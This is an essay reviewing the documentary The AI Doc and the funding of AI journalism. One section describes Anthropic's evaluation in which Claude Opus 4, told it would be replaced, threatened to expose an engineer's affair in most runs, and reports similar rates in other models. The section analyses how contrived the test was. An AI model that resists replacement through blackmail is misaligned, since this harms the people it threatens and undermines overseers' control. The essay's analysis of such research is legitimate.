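Throughout *The AI Doc*, Daniel Roher asks his interviewees whether this is a good time to have a child. Eliezer Yudkowsky won't have one as things stand, and Dario Amodei thinks people should do whatever they would have done anyway. The optimists reply that there has never been a better time. *Movie Review*, by thezvi, gives the fullest account of these exchanges. The table combines it with *The AI Doc is an overwrought hype piece*, Pulliam-Moore's (2026) review for The Verge.

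| Part of the film | Some of the speakers | What they argue |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimists | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Connor Leahy, Jeffrey Ladish, Tristan Harris | AI that is more capable than people and has other goals could wipe them out, much as road builders destroy an anthill |
| Optimists | Peter Diamandis, Guillaume Verdon, Reid Hoffman, Daniela Amodei | Technology has improved life before and will again, for example through better health care |
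| Critics of the industry | Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Karen Hao | AI already does harm through deepfakes, inequality and underpaid labour |
| Chief executives | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis | Testing, help from governments and international coordination can make AI safer |
| Call to action | Tristan Harris | People should press for a narrow path between racing ahead and stopping |

The optimists get plenty of screen time but offer little argument, and equal time doesn't help a side much if viewers hear only its weakest case. thezvi, who worries about existential risk himself, complains that their case amounts to saying that technology was good before, although there are better reasons to think extinction is unlikely. Only the filmmakers know whether they cut anyone who offered those reasons.

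Roher stages a hopeful ending with babies, then replaces it with an appeal to call Congress and seek an international treaty, with a QR code that leads to the campaign's website. In Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt objects that the film casts Harris as the moderate between two extremes. His Center for Humane Technology had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people concerned about existential risk. She also cites a podcast on which the producers told Harris that he had approached them after ChatGPT came out, and that they chose AI as their subject after watching his talk *The AI Dilemma*. Harris wasn't a producer, but he influenced the film from the start. The critic for The Voice of San Francisco thought that if anyone in the film was telling it like it is, it was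 Harris, and viewers who agree might want to know about his earlier role.

### Too balanced, too gentle or too alarming

The makers present the film as a balanced, nonpartisan call to action. Its ending takes sides, though a film can do that and still avoid party politics. Silverstein, writing for the Sundance festival, thought the film "never pretends neutrality is the goal".

People on opposite sides of the argument about existential risk liked Roher's film. Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development, called it pretty balanced in the end, and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt AI development, highly recommended it. Their approval is fairly good evidence that Roher did not misrepresent either of them. People concerned with present harms had more complaints. Engadget's reviewer, in *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI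 future*, wanted more of Gebru, who appears only briefly, and Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, wanted harder questions about who would benefit from AI. After the Dartmouth screening, the panel agreed that the film had brought in diverse voices but had amplified the hype and anxiety that help AI companies win investment and contracts. Pulliam-Moore found it odd that two filmmakers had almost nothing to say about what AI is doing to filmmaking, as did TheWrap's critic in *‘The AI Doc’ Review* (2026).

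Many reviewers thought Roher was too gentle with the three chief executives he interviewed (Musk and Zuckerberg are absent). TheWrap's critic objected that he gave the executives as much credence as their critics without addressing the executives' enormous financial interest. Altman, for example, told Roher that OpenAI could use its lead over competitors to make AI safe. thezvi, who otherwise defends the friendly interviews, doubts that OpenAI had a lead over Anthropic even then. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei told Roher, "This train isn't going to stop," and said that anyone who stepped in front of it would get squished. A firmer interviewer would have asked Amodei about his own role, since he runs one of the companies pushing AI forward. In September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down.

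The film as a whole left some reviewers confused. Engadget's critic felt "a bit of whiplash" between utopia and extinction. Screen Anarchy's critic thought the film's refusal to take a side seemed noncommittal but reflected real uncertainty. Christy Lemire, in a review on Rotten Tomatoes, found "no actual answer but food for thought". Weiss-Blatt, by contrast, thought the film absorbed the panic about AI instead of investigating it.

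A film can be both too gentle with executives and too alarming about extinction, especially when some of the executives warn of extinction themselves. Complaints from both directions therefore don't prove that a film is balanced, though filmmakers sometimes take them as proof.

### The model that blackmailed an engineer

The film's most repeated story is about Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. According to Weiss-Blatt, Roher asks whether anybody taught the model to blackmail someone, and Ladish answers, "No, it learned to do that on its own."

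The original test appears in the report that Anthropic published with the model in May 2025. Researchers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. They also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and sharing its values.

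The researchers had deliberately left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When it had other ways to argue for its survival, such as emailing pleas to decision makers, it strongly favoured those. The 84% is therefore a rate for one extreme situation, and the test didn't measure how often such situations arise. Suppose companies use a model for a million tasks, and one task in 100,000 combines an imminent replacement, a compromising secret and no other way to resist. At the 84% rate, the model would make about eight threats. If one task in 1,000 combined those conditions, it would make 840.

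Ladish's answer is right in a narrow sense, since nobody instructed the model to blackmail anyone. But "on its own" leaves out how hard the researchers worked to produce the result. Weiss-Blatt says it took hundreds of versions of the prompt. The phrase also doesn't explain where the behaviour came from. According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic's researchers later traced it to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Roher couldn't have included that explanation, which came out in May 2026, but he could have described the test.

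Some critics think the test shows very little. *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* quotes Joseph Howley, a classicist at Columbia University, who called such models "cooperative role-playing systems" and thought Anthropic had got just the breathless coverage it wanted. But *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic found similar behaviour in other companies' models in a follow-up study in June 2025, at rates of up to 96%, so the behaviour was not limited to one product. Claude Opus 4 also resorted to blackmail far more often when its written reasoning described the scenario as real, according to a passage Willison quotes from the study. If the model had merely been play-acting for an obvious test, the pattern should have been reversed. This isn't conclusive, because Anthropic had also found that its models' written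 reasoning often omits important influences on what they do.

The post *contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* gives the best defence of contrived tests. They aim to find out whether a model can produce a behaviour at all, and under what conditions, not how it usually behaves. Engineers crash cars into walls for the same reason. But a film that showed the result of such a test without explaining the setup would mislead viewers about the model's normal behaviour.

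Reviewers' retellings suggest that some context was lost. In Silverstein's version, an AI system "learned how to blackmail a CEO because it feared it would be replaced". This changes the engineer to a chief executive, omits the fact that the company was fictional, and attributes fear to the model. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, warn that such wording can assume mental capacities that are in dispute. The wording may have little effect on opinion, since Hou and colleagues found that human terms for AI made little difference to readers' views. Leaving out the test conditions probably misleads people more than the human terms do.

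Hou and colleagues gave some of their readers a passage in which Anthropic added that it knew of no such behaviour in real use. OpenAI's agents have since broken into a real company, which makes the general worry more credible but doesn't make the film's account of the blackmail test more complete.

### Sandwiches and drinking water

Leahy tells Roher that selling a sandwich involves more regulation than developing AI. Weiss-Blatt calls this false, because laws on discrimination, consumer protection, privacy and employment already apply to AI. Those laws do apply, but most of them govern what a company does with a product, while Leahy was talking about developing it. An American sandwich shop needs a permit and gets inspections, but no federal law requires a comparable check before a company trains or releases a model. Leahy's claim is defensible as a remark about advance checks but wrong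 as a description of all the law that applies to AI.

Hao warns in the film that people near data centres may be at risk of running out of drinking water. Weiss-Blatt replies that data centres in Maricopa County, a dry part of Arizona, used about 905 million gallons in a year, or 0.1% of the county's water, while its golf courses used 29 billion gallons. She adds that Hao had to correct a water figure in her own book that was off by a factor of 4,500. These are good reasons to doubt that data centres threaten the water supply of whole regions. But a county-wide figure doesn't show whether one large data centre would strain a small town's wells, so Hao's claim needs to be supported with measurements from a specific place.

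Weiss-Blatt, who also writes a newsletter called "AI Panic", is not always fair herself. She introduces Yudkowsky as an author of Harry Potter fan fiction, which is true but leaves out his more than twenty years of work on AI risk.

### *The Social Dilemma* and *Ghost in the Machine*

*The Social Dilemma* has a narrower range of speakers than *The AI Doc*. Jeff Orlowski built the film around people who had left Facebook, Google and other technology companies, and added acted scenes in which a team behind the screen works to keep a teenager on his phone.

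Facebook replied that *The Social Dilemma* "buries the substance in sensationalism". It denied that users are its product and said that selling advertisements lets it connect people for free. Barnet and Bossio, in *Netflix's The Social Dilemma highlights the problem with social media*, compare this to saying that chicken feed is free for battery hens. Facebook also complained, correctly, that the film included nobody who still worked at the companies it criticizes. Facebook's obvious self-interest doesn't make its complaint wrong, but its reply would have been more persuasive if it had also published its own research on how Instagram affected teenagers.

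Barnet and Bossio also object that the film relies on former executives as moral authorities and largely omits the digital rights campaigners who had been trying to hold those executives to account for decades.

In *The Social Diatribe*, the psychologist Aiken (2020) agrees that online harms are serious, but finds Orlowski's film so one-sided that it would lose its audience. She asks why he had not interviewed scientists from a range of disciplines. He had interviewed at least two, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and the psychiatrist Anna Lembke. Her stronger objection is that researchers disagreed about how much digital media affects young people's well-being. Jean Twenge linked its use to lower well-being. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, using three very large data sets, found a negative association, but one too small to justify a change in policy. The film presents only Haidt's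 side of this dispute.

Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine* has the opposite emphasis from *The AI Doc*. According to Sundance Institute's *“Ghost in the Machine” Is a Documentary*, a company had invited Veatch to test a tool that would supposedly democratise filmmaking, then discouraged her questions about it. Her film treats promises of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks, as sales pitches to investors. It also gives eugenics, which *The AI Doc* leaves out, a central place in the history of AI.

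An idea's disreputable history doesn't make it false. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, two leading eugenicists, also developed the statistics of correlation, which critics of AI use too. The film explains the forecasts as a sales pitch, but a sales pitch can be true, and the explanation doesn't fit every forecaster. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, left Google so that he could criticise the technology freely.

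### The High Court's test for a campaigning film

In 2007 an English judge had to decide how accurate a campaigning film must be. Stewart Dimmock, a lorry driver and school governor from Kent, had sued under the Education Act 1996 over the government's plan to send *An Inconvenient Truth* to every state secondary school in England. The Act forbids schools to promote partisan political views in their teaching and requires them to take reasonable steps to present opposing views on political issues to pupils in a balanced way.

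Mr Justice Burton compared the film with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. He found good support for Al Gore's four main claims: temperatures are rising, human emissions are the main cause, the effects will be serious if nobody acts, and people can do something about it. He also found nine departures from mainstream science, which he called "errors", in quotation marks:

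- Gore suggested that melting ice could raise the sea by up to 20 feet in the near future. Burton called this "distinctly alarmist", because such a rise would take millennia.
- Gore blamed global warming for Hurricane Katrina, the drying of Lake Chad and the loss of snow on Mount Kilimanjaro. The evidence did not establish any of the three.
- He cited polar bears that had drowned while searching for ice. The only study before the court described four bears that had drowned in a storm.
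- The other four concerned the evacuation of Pacific islands, the shutdown of an ocean current, coral bleaching, and two graphs of temperature and carbon dioxide.

Burton still allowed schools to show the film, provided teachers received guidance notes pointing out where Gore departed from the mainstream. He thought the schools would have broken the law without the notes. He interpreted "balanced" as fair and dispassionate, so teachers did not have to give equal time to people who deny that humans are warming the planet.

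The ruling applied only to schools, where pupils can't choose to leave, but anyone can use its method, which is to separate a film's central argument from its individual claims, check both against the best available summary of the evidence, and correct the film rather than ban it. A note for *The AI Doc* could explain that the company in the blackmail test was fictional, list the laws that already cover AI, and put data centres' water use in context. The Center for Humane Technology already supplies a discussion guide, but it campaigns with the film, so someone else should list the errors.

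### When the experts disagree

Burton's method needs a mainstream view to measure the film against, and there isn't one on existential risk from AI. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, is the nearest equivalent to the climate panel's work, but it describes experts' disagreement about losing control of AI without settling it. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the risk was 5%, but the average was more than three times as high, so a minority must have given much higher figures.

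In the film, Harris says that friends of his who work on AI risk think their children "won't see high school". He may well be reporting their beliefs accurately, but the remark would mislead viewers who took it for the usual view among researchers. A guidance note could not fairly call the prediction an error, but it could give the range of estimates and say where this one falls.

False balance means giving two positions equal weight when the evidence for them is unequal. If 95 of 100 specialists agree and a film gives each side 50 minutes, viewers will probably conclude that the field is split. Weiss-Blatt accuses *The AI Doc* of this for setting Yudkowsky beside Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist. TheWrap's critic says nearly the opposite, that the film gave the executives too much credit. Both accusations depend on a prior judgement about whose evidence is better. Weiss-Blatt's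 also depends on which two people she compares, because Bengio, who appears in the film too, has scientific credentials at least as good as Li's and takes existential risk very seriously.

Another problem, the survey suggests, is that a film can give equal time to people who expect extinction and people who expect paradise and still leave out the typical view. A researcher who puts the risk at 5% is neither a pessimist nor an optimist by the film's standards, because they think AI will probably not destroy humanity but that the chance it will is far higher than anyone would accept from an aeroplane.

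Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. This is a reason to hear the pessimists even if they are in the minority. He makes a crude comparison with commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights. The median researcher's estimate of 5% is half a million times as high. Price's principle justifies giving existential risk a good deal of attention, but not making extinction sound probable. A fair film would tell its viewers both how bad the outcome would be and how widely estimates of its probability vary.

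### Does talk of extinction distract institutions?

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments concerned what individual readers think, but many critics apply the distraction hypothesis to institutions. The best-known statement of their case is a 2023 *Nature* editorial, which Price quotes. It urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and compared such talk to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from the real issues. Bender and Alex Hanna told KQED that AI's boosters and its doomers are flip sides of the same coin. Gebru regards existential risk as a diversion by people who have invested heavily in AI companies.

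Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn this into a formal argument:

1. Talk of existential risk (a) increases hype and investment, (b) lets technology executives dominate debates on policy while they call for self-regulation, (c) lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and (d) leads politicians to legislate for future systems.
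2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so their replies need the same checking as anyone else's.

They accept that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but think ChatGPT is the simplest explanation for both the funding and the worry. That seems right, because a product that millions of people use is a better reason to invest than a warning about it. Some investors may still have taken the warnings as a sign of the technology's power, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

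They answer the point about executives by noting that powerful companies have long dominated policy in other industries, usually by playing down the risks, as tobacco companies did. The comparison only partly helps them, because several heads of AI companies publicly agreed that their products might cause extinction. *Nature* also claimed that such talk weakens the case for regulation, but the 2026 elections are evidence against that. If talk of catastrophe protected the industry, its investors should have welcomed politicians who warned of it. Instead, Leading the Future's network spent heavily to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law.

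There is little evidence on either side about how companies steer discussion. Swoboda and colleagues mention that Google's chief executive publicly called biased images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable". This shows that companies do talk about present harms when their brand is at stake, but one example can't show what they usually talk about.

The claim about legislation looks stronger now than it did when Swoboda and colleagues examined it. They could cite Governor Newsom's signing of bills on deepfakes and his veto of SB 1047 as evidence against it. Since then, California and New York have passed laws on catastrophic risk, while Colorado has weakened its AI Act. But the lawsuits against Colorado's act were not about extinction, and members of Congress have been more willing to give up state rules on catastrophic risk than protections for children.

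The second premise holds only if attention and money are limited, so that one cause's gain is another's loss. Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that interest in AI ethics grew or held steady as worry about existential risk increased. This doesn't rule out distraction. Suppose foundations give $8 million a year to work on present harms and $2 million to work on existential risk, and a few years later they give $9 million and $7 million. Funding for present harms has risen by $1 million, but its share has fallen from 80% to 56%. A defender can cite the increase and a critic the smaller share, but neither figure shows how much present harms would have received if nobody had talked about extinction. The best evidence would be the records of a foundation that had to choose between two particular applications.

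Price thinks the conflict is unnecessary because good regulation has to deal with both kinds of risk. An audit or a duty to report incidents can address both. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some measures do not, such as removing biased material from training data, which might do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

A film's running time is limited, so the more time Roher gave to extinction in *The AI Doc*, the less he had for Gebru or for the underpaid workers who label the companies' data. Pulliam-Moore thought the film hurried past those workers.

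## Who pays for AI journalism, and what the coverage says

News outlets have far more room than a film to cover AI's risks, and researchers have counted how they use it. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examines news from 27 countries in six regions of the world and sorts the harms that articles attribute to AI into six categories. From most to least common, they were:

1. societal risks
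2. legal and rights-related risks
3. cognitive risks (effects on how people think)
4. content safety risks (harmful material)
5. existential risks
6. environmental risks

The order was similar everywhere, though existential risks came fourth in Europe and content safety risks came third in the Middle East. The paper calls existential risks "a small but not entirely insignificant part" of the reporting. A companion study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), found that priorities varied more between individual countries, and between left- and right-leaning outlets in the United States.

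This is some evidence against the claim that talk of extinction has crowded present harms out of the news. But "societal risks" is a broad category that can include forecasts as well as harms people already suffer. Both studies also count only negative effects, so they don't show how much coverage AI's benefits got. Earlier research suggests they got a lot. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a study that found New York Times coverage of AI had consistently shown more optimism than pessimism.

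The tone of AI coverage seems to have changed after ChatGPT's release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) covers 5,846 articles from the most visited free English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after the release. The researchers used software to label the kind of situation each sentence describes, such as someone making a statement or something being in danger. After the release, coverage of AI grew about tenfold, linked AI more closely with danger, and relied more on comments from experts and political leaders.

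### What the counts can't show

A tenfold increase in coverage makes percentages misleading. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles on AI in the first six months, of which 2% mention extinction, and 1,000 in the next six months, of which 4% do. The percentage has only doubled, but the number of articles mentioning extinction has risen from 2 to 40. A reader would notice the rise in the number much more than the rise in the percentage.

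Neither number shows why coverage changed, and the study says its counts can't establish causality. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter also came out in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Editors may have been responding to ChatGPT, the letter, their readers or each other.

Commercial pressure could also produce alarming coverage without any campaign. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020. They concluded that stories about AI in everyday life are told less often because they attract less attention and advertising revenue. This explanation is plausible, but the interviews show what experts believed about the media, not what the media published.

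In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety. Brett Neely, an editor who helps oversee AI coverage at the American public broadcaster NPR, said in *For reporters covering AI, keeping up with story is both tough* (Rose, 2026) that the resignation changed the pace of coverage and raised the audience's interest, though it did not necessarily change how NPR covers AI. The week after the story broke, he edited a basic explanation of why some people fear for humanity. He also wanted reporters to discuss harms that are already happening, and not only whether someone is "building Skynet".

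### The Tarbell Center

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a San Francisco nonprofit that started in 2022, pays journalists to cover AI. Its fellows train for three months and work as newsroom reporters for nine. The center's *Fellowship* lists salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows. Hosts have included Time, Bloomberg, The Verge, the Los Angeles Times, NBC News, CBS News and MIT Technology Review.

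The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. At current rates, 16 fellows would cost between $1.2 million and $2.2 million a year in salaries alone.

Tarbell also gives grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for individual stories. In October 2026 it announced plans to give newsrooms and other media ventures at least $10 million by the end of 2027, mostly in grants of $50,000 to $500,000. The first two recipients were *Machine Gods*, a video podcast that NPR distributes ($480,000), and NPR's own Power and Influence team ($250,000). Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, puts the centre's earlier giving at about $400,000 over four years. The new fund is about 25 times that figure, which can't include the fellows' salaries.

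Most of the known money comes from donors who worry about existential risk. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have each given between $100,000 and $1 million, the Examiner reports. Open Philanthropy was unusually frank about the purpose of one $999,000 grant to support the fellowship. Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good* reproduces the grant entry, in which Open Philanthropy lists it under "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". The donor evidently expected the fellowship to serve its cause in some way, whatever the fellows went on to write.

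Tarbell says two firewalls protect the journalism, one between its donors and its work and one between itself and the newsrooms it supports. Fellows take their assignments from editors at the host newsroom. The centre names every donor who gives more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support.

The firewalls cover what fellows write, but not how they are selected. Tarbell gives applicants a work test and an interview before they meet any newsroom, and it designs the AI course they take first. It says it judges applicants on their journalism and understanding of AI, not their ideology. Even so, if donors' views do affect coverage, it is most likely through selection and training, because nobody would have to interfere with a story.

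The centre also has its own publication, Transformer, which makes less claim to neutrality. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* says that Coefficient Giving is its main funder and that it has some core views on AI but is otherwise open to a wide range of opinions. Readers can take the publication's position into account if they look at that page, whereas someone reading a fellow's article in a general newspaper has less reason to suspect that an outside group with an interest in the subject pays the reporter.

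### OpenAI's complaint

Tarbell's fellow at NBC News wrote its article on OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits. According to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), OpenAI privately complained to NBC, pointing out that the Future of Life Institute, one of the nonprofits in the story, partly funds Tarbell. NBC added a note disclosing the connection.

OpenAI was right about the disclosure, which NBC should have published with the article. Readers need to know when a subject of a story helps pay its writer, even indirectly. But according to Tani, OpenAI was frustrated by who had paid for the reporting, not by the reporting itself. The company's Jason Kwon also publicly confirmed and defended the subpoena to Encode. The conflict of interest gives readers more reason to question the article's emphasis than its facts.

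Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, replied that OpenAI was trying to discredit independent reporting instead of addressing its findings. Coefficient Giving said it had no involvement in coverage decisions. OpenAI declined to comment to Tani. Tani thought fellows had produced legitimate scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic or positive about AI, but he still advised editors to think twice about accepting journalists paid by an outside organisation with a point of view. His employer, the news site Semafor, had taken a fellow and ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

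### Other grants, including OpenAI's

Philanthropy pays for a lot of journalism unrelated to AI. The Los Angeles Times' *As local news deserts grow, nonprofit invests nearly $600 million in journalism* (2026) describes Press Forward, which supports local news with money from 144 funders and has invested about 60 times as much as Tarbell has pledged for its new fund. Some grants are for a particular subject. Proof News, which does data-driven investigations, lists among its donors a "responsible technology" programme of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group.

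Open Philanthropy also gave $1 million to The Argument, a centre-left magazine, for journalism about economic growth and related policies. The Washington Examiner sees the donor's influence in headlines such as "We need to be able to sue AI companies". But the magazine also published the survey that found AI a low priority for voters, an inconvenient result for anyone claiming that the public wants action.

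AI companies also fund newsrooms. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024) reports the first of two large grants to the Lenfest Institute, which supports local journalism. Each participating newsroom got $500,000 to employ someone for two years to develop uses of AI. Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (2026) reports that OpenAI made the second grant in September 2026, half of it in credits for its products. OpenAI also supports the American Journalism Project, which funds nonprofit local newsrooms. American Journalism Project's *The Product & AI Studio expands with renewed OpenAI support* reports that the first $5 million came in 2023, and Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reports the renewal.

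| Payer | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarbell Center | *Machine Gods* and NPR, 2026 | $730,000 | Covering AI |
| Open Philanthropy | The Argument, 2025 | $1 million | Journalism on growth and related policies |
| OpenAI | American Journalism Project, 2023 and 2026 | $10 million, plus $3 million in credits | Using AI in local newsrooms |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | Lenfest Institute, 2024 | $5 million, plus $5 million in credits | Using AI in newsrooms |
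| OpenAI | Lenfest Institute, 2026 | $5 million, plus $5 million in credits | Using AI in newsrooms |

OpenAI's share of these grants is about $28 million, including $10.5 million in credits. The company has also begun working with the journalism schools at the City University of New York and Northwestern University (OpenAI, 2026).

Most of this money funds newsrooms' use of AI, whereas Tarbell's funds their coverage of it. A publisher that depends on OpenAI for staff, software or income has a reason to avoid a quarrel with the company, even if a grant for an engineer gives OpenAI no obvious influence over technology reporters. OpenAI describes its support for local news as part of its mission rather than a commercial necessity, though newsrooms also learn to use its products through the credits. The Seattle Times receives both kinds of funding, as a partner in Tarbell's fellowship and one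 of the first recipients of the Lenfest money.

### Paid creators and sponsored shows

The hosts of *Machine Gods*, Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, own the show and produce it independently. NPR licenses it and sells the sponsorship. NPR's public editor, Kelly McBride, lists the sponsors in a November column (NPR, 2026). Four are technology companies, including an app builder and a security service, and the fifth is 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that steers people towards work on AI risk.

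Roose and Newton read the advertisements themselves. Advertisers pay more for host-read advertisements because listeners trust hosts, and McBride worries that the practice blurs the line between journalism and paid content. Listeners can at least tell that 80,000 Hours has paid for the time. The hosts have also disclosed that Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic.

McBride's column discusses the advertisements, Newton's fiancé and missing picture credits, but not the $480,000 grant from Tarbell. Coefficient Giving has been the largest funder of both Tarbell and 80,000 Hours, so some of its money probably reaches the show through both. Roose told Semafor that Tarbell had not interfered with editorial decisions when Newton worked with it earlier.

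Advocacy nonprofits and their donors also pay creators directly. Rational Animations, for example, said it had spent $4.4 million in grant money. The Future of Life Institute runs the Digital Media Accelerator, a programme for creators who explain AI and its risks. A grant that supports a whole channel is harder for viewers to notice than an advertisement, because no part of any video is marked as paid.

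The industry's payments to influencers are even harder to trace. Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, can keep its donors and most of the people it pays secret. An American nonprofit's tax return lists only its five highest-paid outside contractors, and only those who got more than $100,000. A group could therefore pay 200 influencers $5,000 each, or $1 million in total, without naming any of them. If it used an agency, the return might name the agency but not the influencers. Nonprofits that warn about AI file the same form, so public records can't show which side pays influencers more.

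### Does the funding bias the coverage?

Critics of these arrangements rarely spell out the whole argument, which has three premises:

1. Funders choose the topics.
2. The topics they choose change what the public reads and hears.
3. That coverage changes policy.

The first claim is partly true. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists eight priorities for the new fund, including the conduct of leading AI companies, lobbying, AI incidents, China and the labour market. Only one, AI's "transformative potential", plainly invites stories about benefits. *Tarbell Center opens applications for journalism grants on AI reporting* (Otoibhi) lists six priorities for the smaller grants, and none of them plainly invites such stories. Neither list names existential risk. Tarbell therefore helps choose the subjects it pays people to cover, but the newsroom chooses the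 stories and what they conclude.

The Washington Examiner tried to test the second premise by reviewing what the 2025 fellows published, and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. But it did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters, who also write about these subjects. Most of its examples were about present harms, such as chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, biased models and data centres' energy use. This mix is not what one would expect if donors were buying coverage of extinction, and it looks similar to what *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* found in the news generally.

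A small number of fellows could still have a noticeable effect if few other people cover AI full-time. Suppose 60 staff reporters devote 10% of their stories to existential risk, and 16 fellows, who write just as many stories each, devote 30%. The overall share would be

(60 × 10% + 16 × 30%) / 76 ≈ 14%.

The fellows would have raised the share of stories about existential risk by about four percentage points. If they devoted 12% of their stories to the subject, the share would rise by less than half a point. Researchers could check which estimate is closer by comparing fellows with other reporters on the same beat in the same newsrooms before, during and after the fellowship, but nobody seems to have done this.

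A simple comparison could mislead in either direction. People who apply for the fellowship may already be interested in AI risk and would have written about it anyway. Or a newsroom might assign safety stories to its fellow so that its staff can cover company earnings. The fellow's articles would then look very different even if the newsroom's total output hadn't changed.

The third premise depends heavily on the kind of coverage. Even the news of the attack on Hugging Face did little to make AI a priority for voters. Reporting that reveals documents has a better record, as the investigation of Instagram after Frances Haugen's disclosures suggests. If Tarbell's money affects policy, it will probably do so through investigations of companies, which come first on its list of priorities. Such investigations may help a campaign, but the public also has good reason to want them.

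### How newsrooms and donors reply

The usual defence of donor-funded journalism is a firewall between donors and editorial decisions. Many nonprofit newsrooms have adopted the standards of the Institute for Nonprofit News, an American association, which allow donations for coverage of a particular topic as long as the newsroom keeps control of the stories. A firewall can prevent a donor from changing an article, but it can't do much about articles that go unwritten for lack of funding.

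Donors can also reduce their influence by pooling money. Press Forward's Chicago chapter collected nearly $1 million from 12 donors for reporting on immigration and divided it among 12 organisations, partly because foundations feared being accused of influencing the news. No single donor could easily punish an outlet for a story it disliked, though the donors still chose the subject. A similar fund for AI journalism could include donors who disagree about existential risk, which would answer critics better than another statement about editorial independence.

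Newsrooms also say they need the money. The number of American counties with no local professional news source rose by 12% in 2026, to 238, and more than two newspapers closed for every outlet that opened. NBC News made major layoffs in October 2025, a month after its Tarbell fellow arrived. Financial need is a good reason to accept outside funding, but the funding could still do harm, because a newsroom with few other sources of income is less able to refuse a funder.

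Commercial income also creates conflicts. TheWrap's *Semafor Names Reed Albergotti San Francisco Bureau Chief With New AI Podcast* reports that Google Workspace with Gemini, Google's AI model, is the exclusive sponsor of the first season of Semafor's show about AI. Vox Media, which owns The Verge, and Time have both hosted Tarbell fellows and licensed their articles to OpenAI. Other publishers have a financial interest in the story because they are suing OpenAI and could win damages. They include The New York Times and the Center for Investigative Reporting, which have sued both OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Microsoft are funding $10 million in grants for AI-powered journalism*.

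These ties show that critics are wrong to treat Tarbell's fellows as an exception in an otherwise disinterested press. But opposing interests don't reliably produce balanced coverage. If a newsroom avoided offending its sponsor in one article and published a fellow's one-sided story in another, its readers would get two biased articles.

### The rules on one sponsored video

Suppose an advocacy nonprofit pays a technology YouTuber $20,000. In a 12-minute video about AI agents that escape from tests, she spends 90 seconds asking viewers to support a ban on superintelligence.

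In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's guides on endorsements require people to disclose any payment that might affect how much the audience trusts their recommendation, unless the audience would already expect the payment. The disclosure has to be hard to miss, so a line in the description below the video may not be enough. But the guides are about advertising, and they cover products, services, companies and even industries, but not clearly political causes. The YouTuber would have to disclose a payment from OpenAI to praise ChatGPT, but the guides probably don't require her to disclose one from the nonprofit to call for a ban, or from an industry group to oppose state AI laws. Election law has a similar gap. A campaign has to report what it spends, but an influencer it pays doesn't generally have to tell her followers.

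British broadcasting law is much stricter. The Communications Act 2003 bans political advertising on television and radio at all times, including advertisements that aim to change the law or influence public opinion on a matter of public controversy. An organisation whose aims are mainly political can't buy any broadcast advertisement, whatever its content. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban by nine votes to eight, in a case brought by an animal welfare group that wanted to broadcast an advertisement about the treatment of primates.

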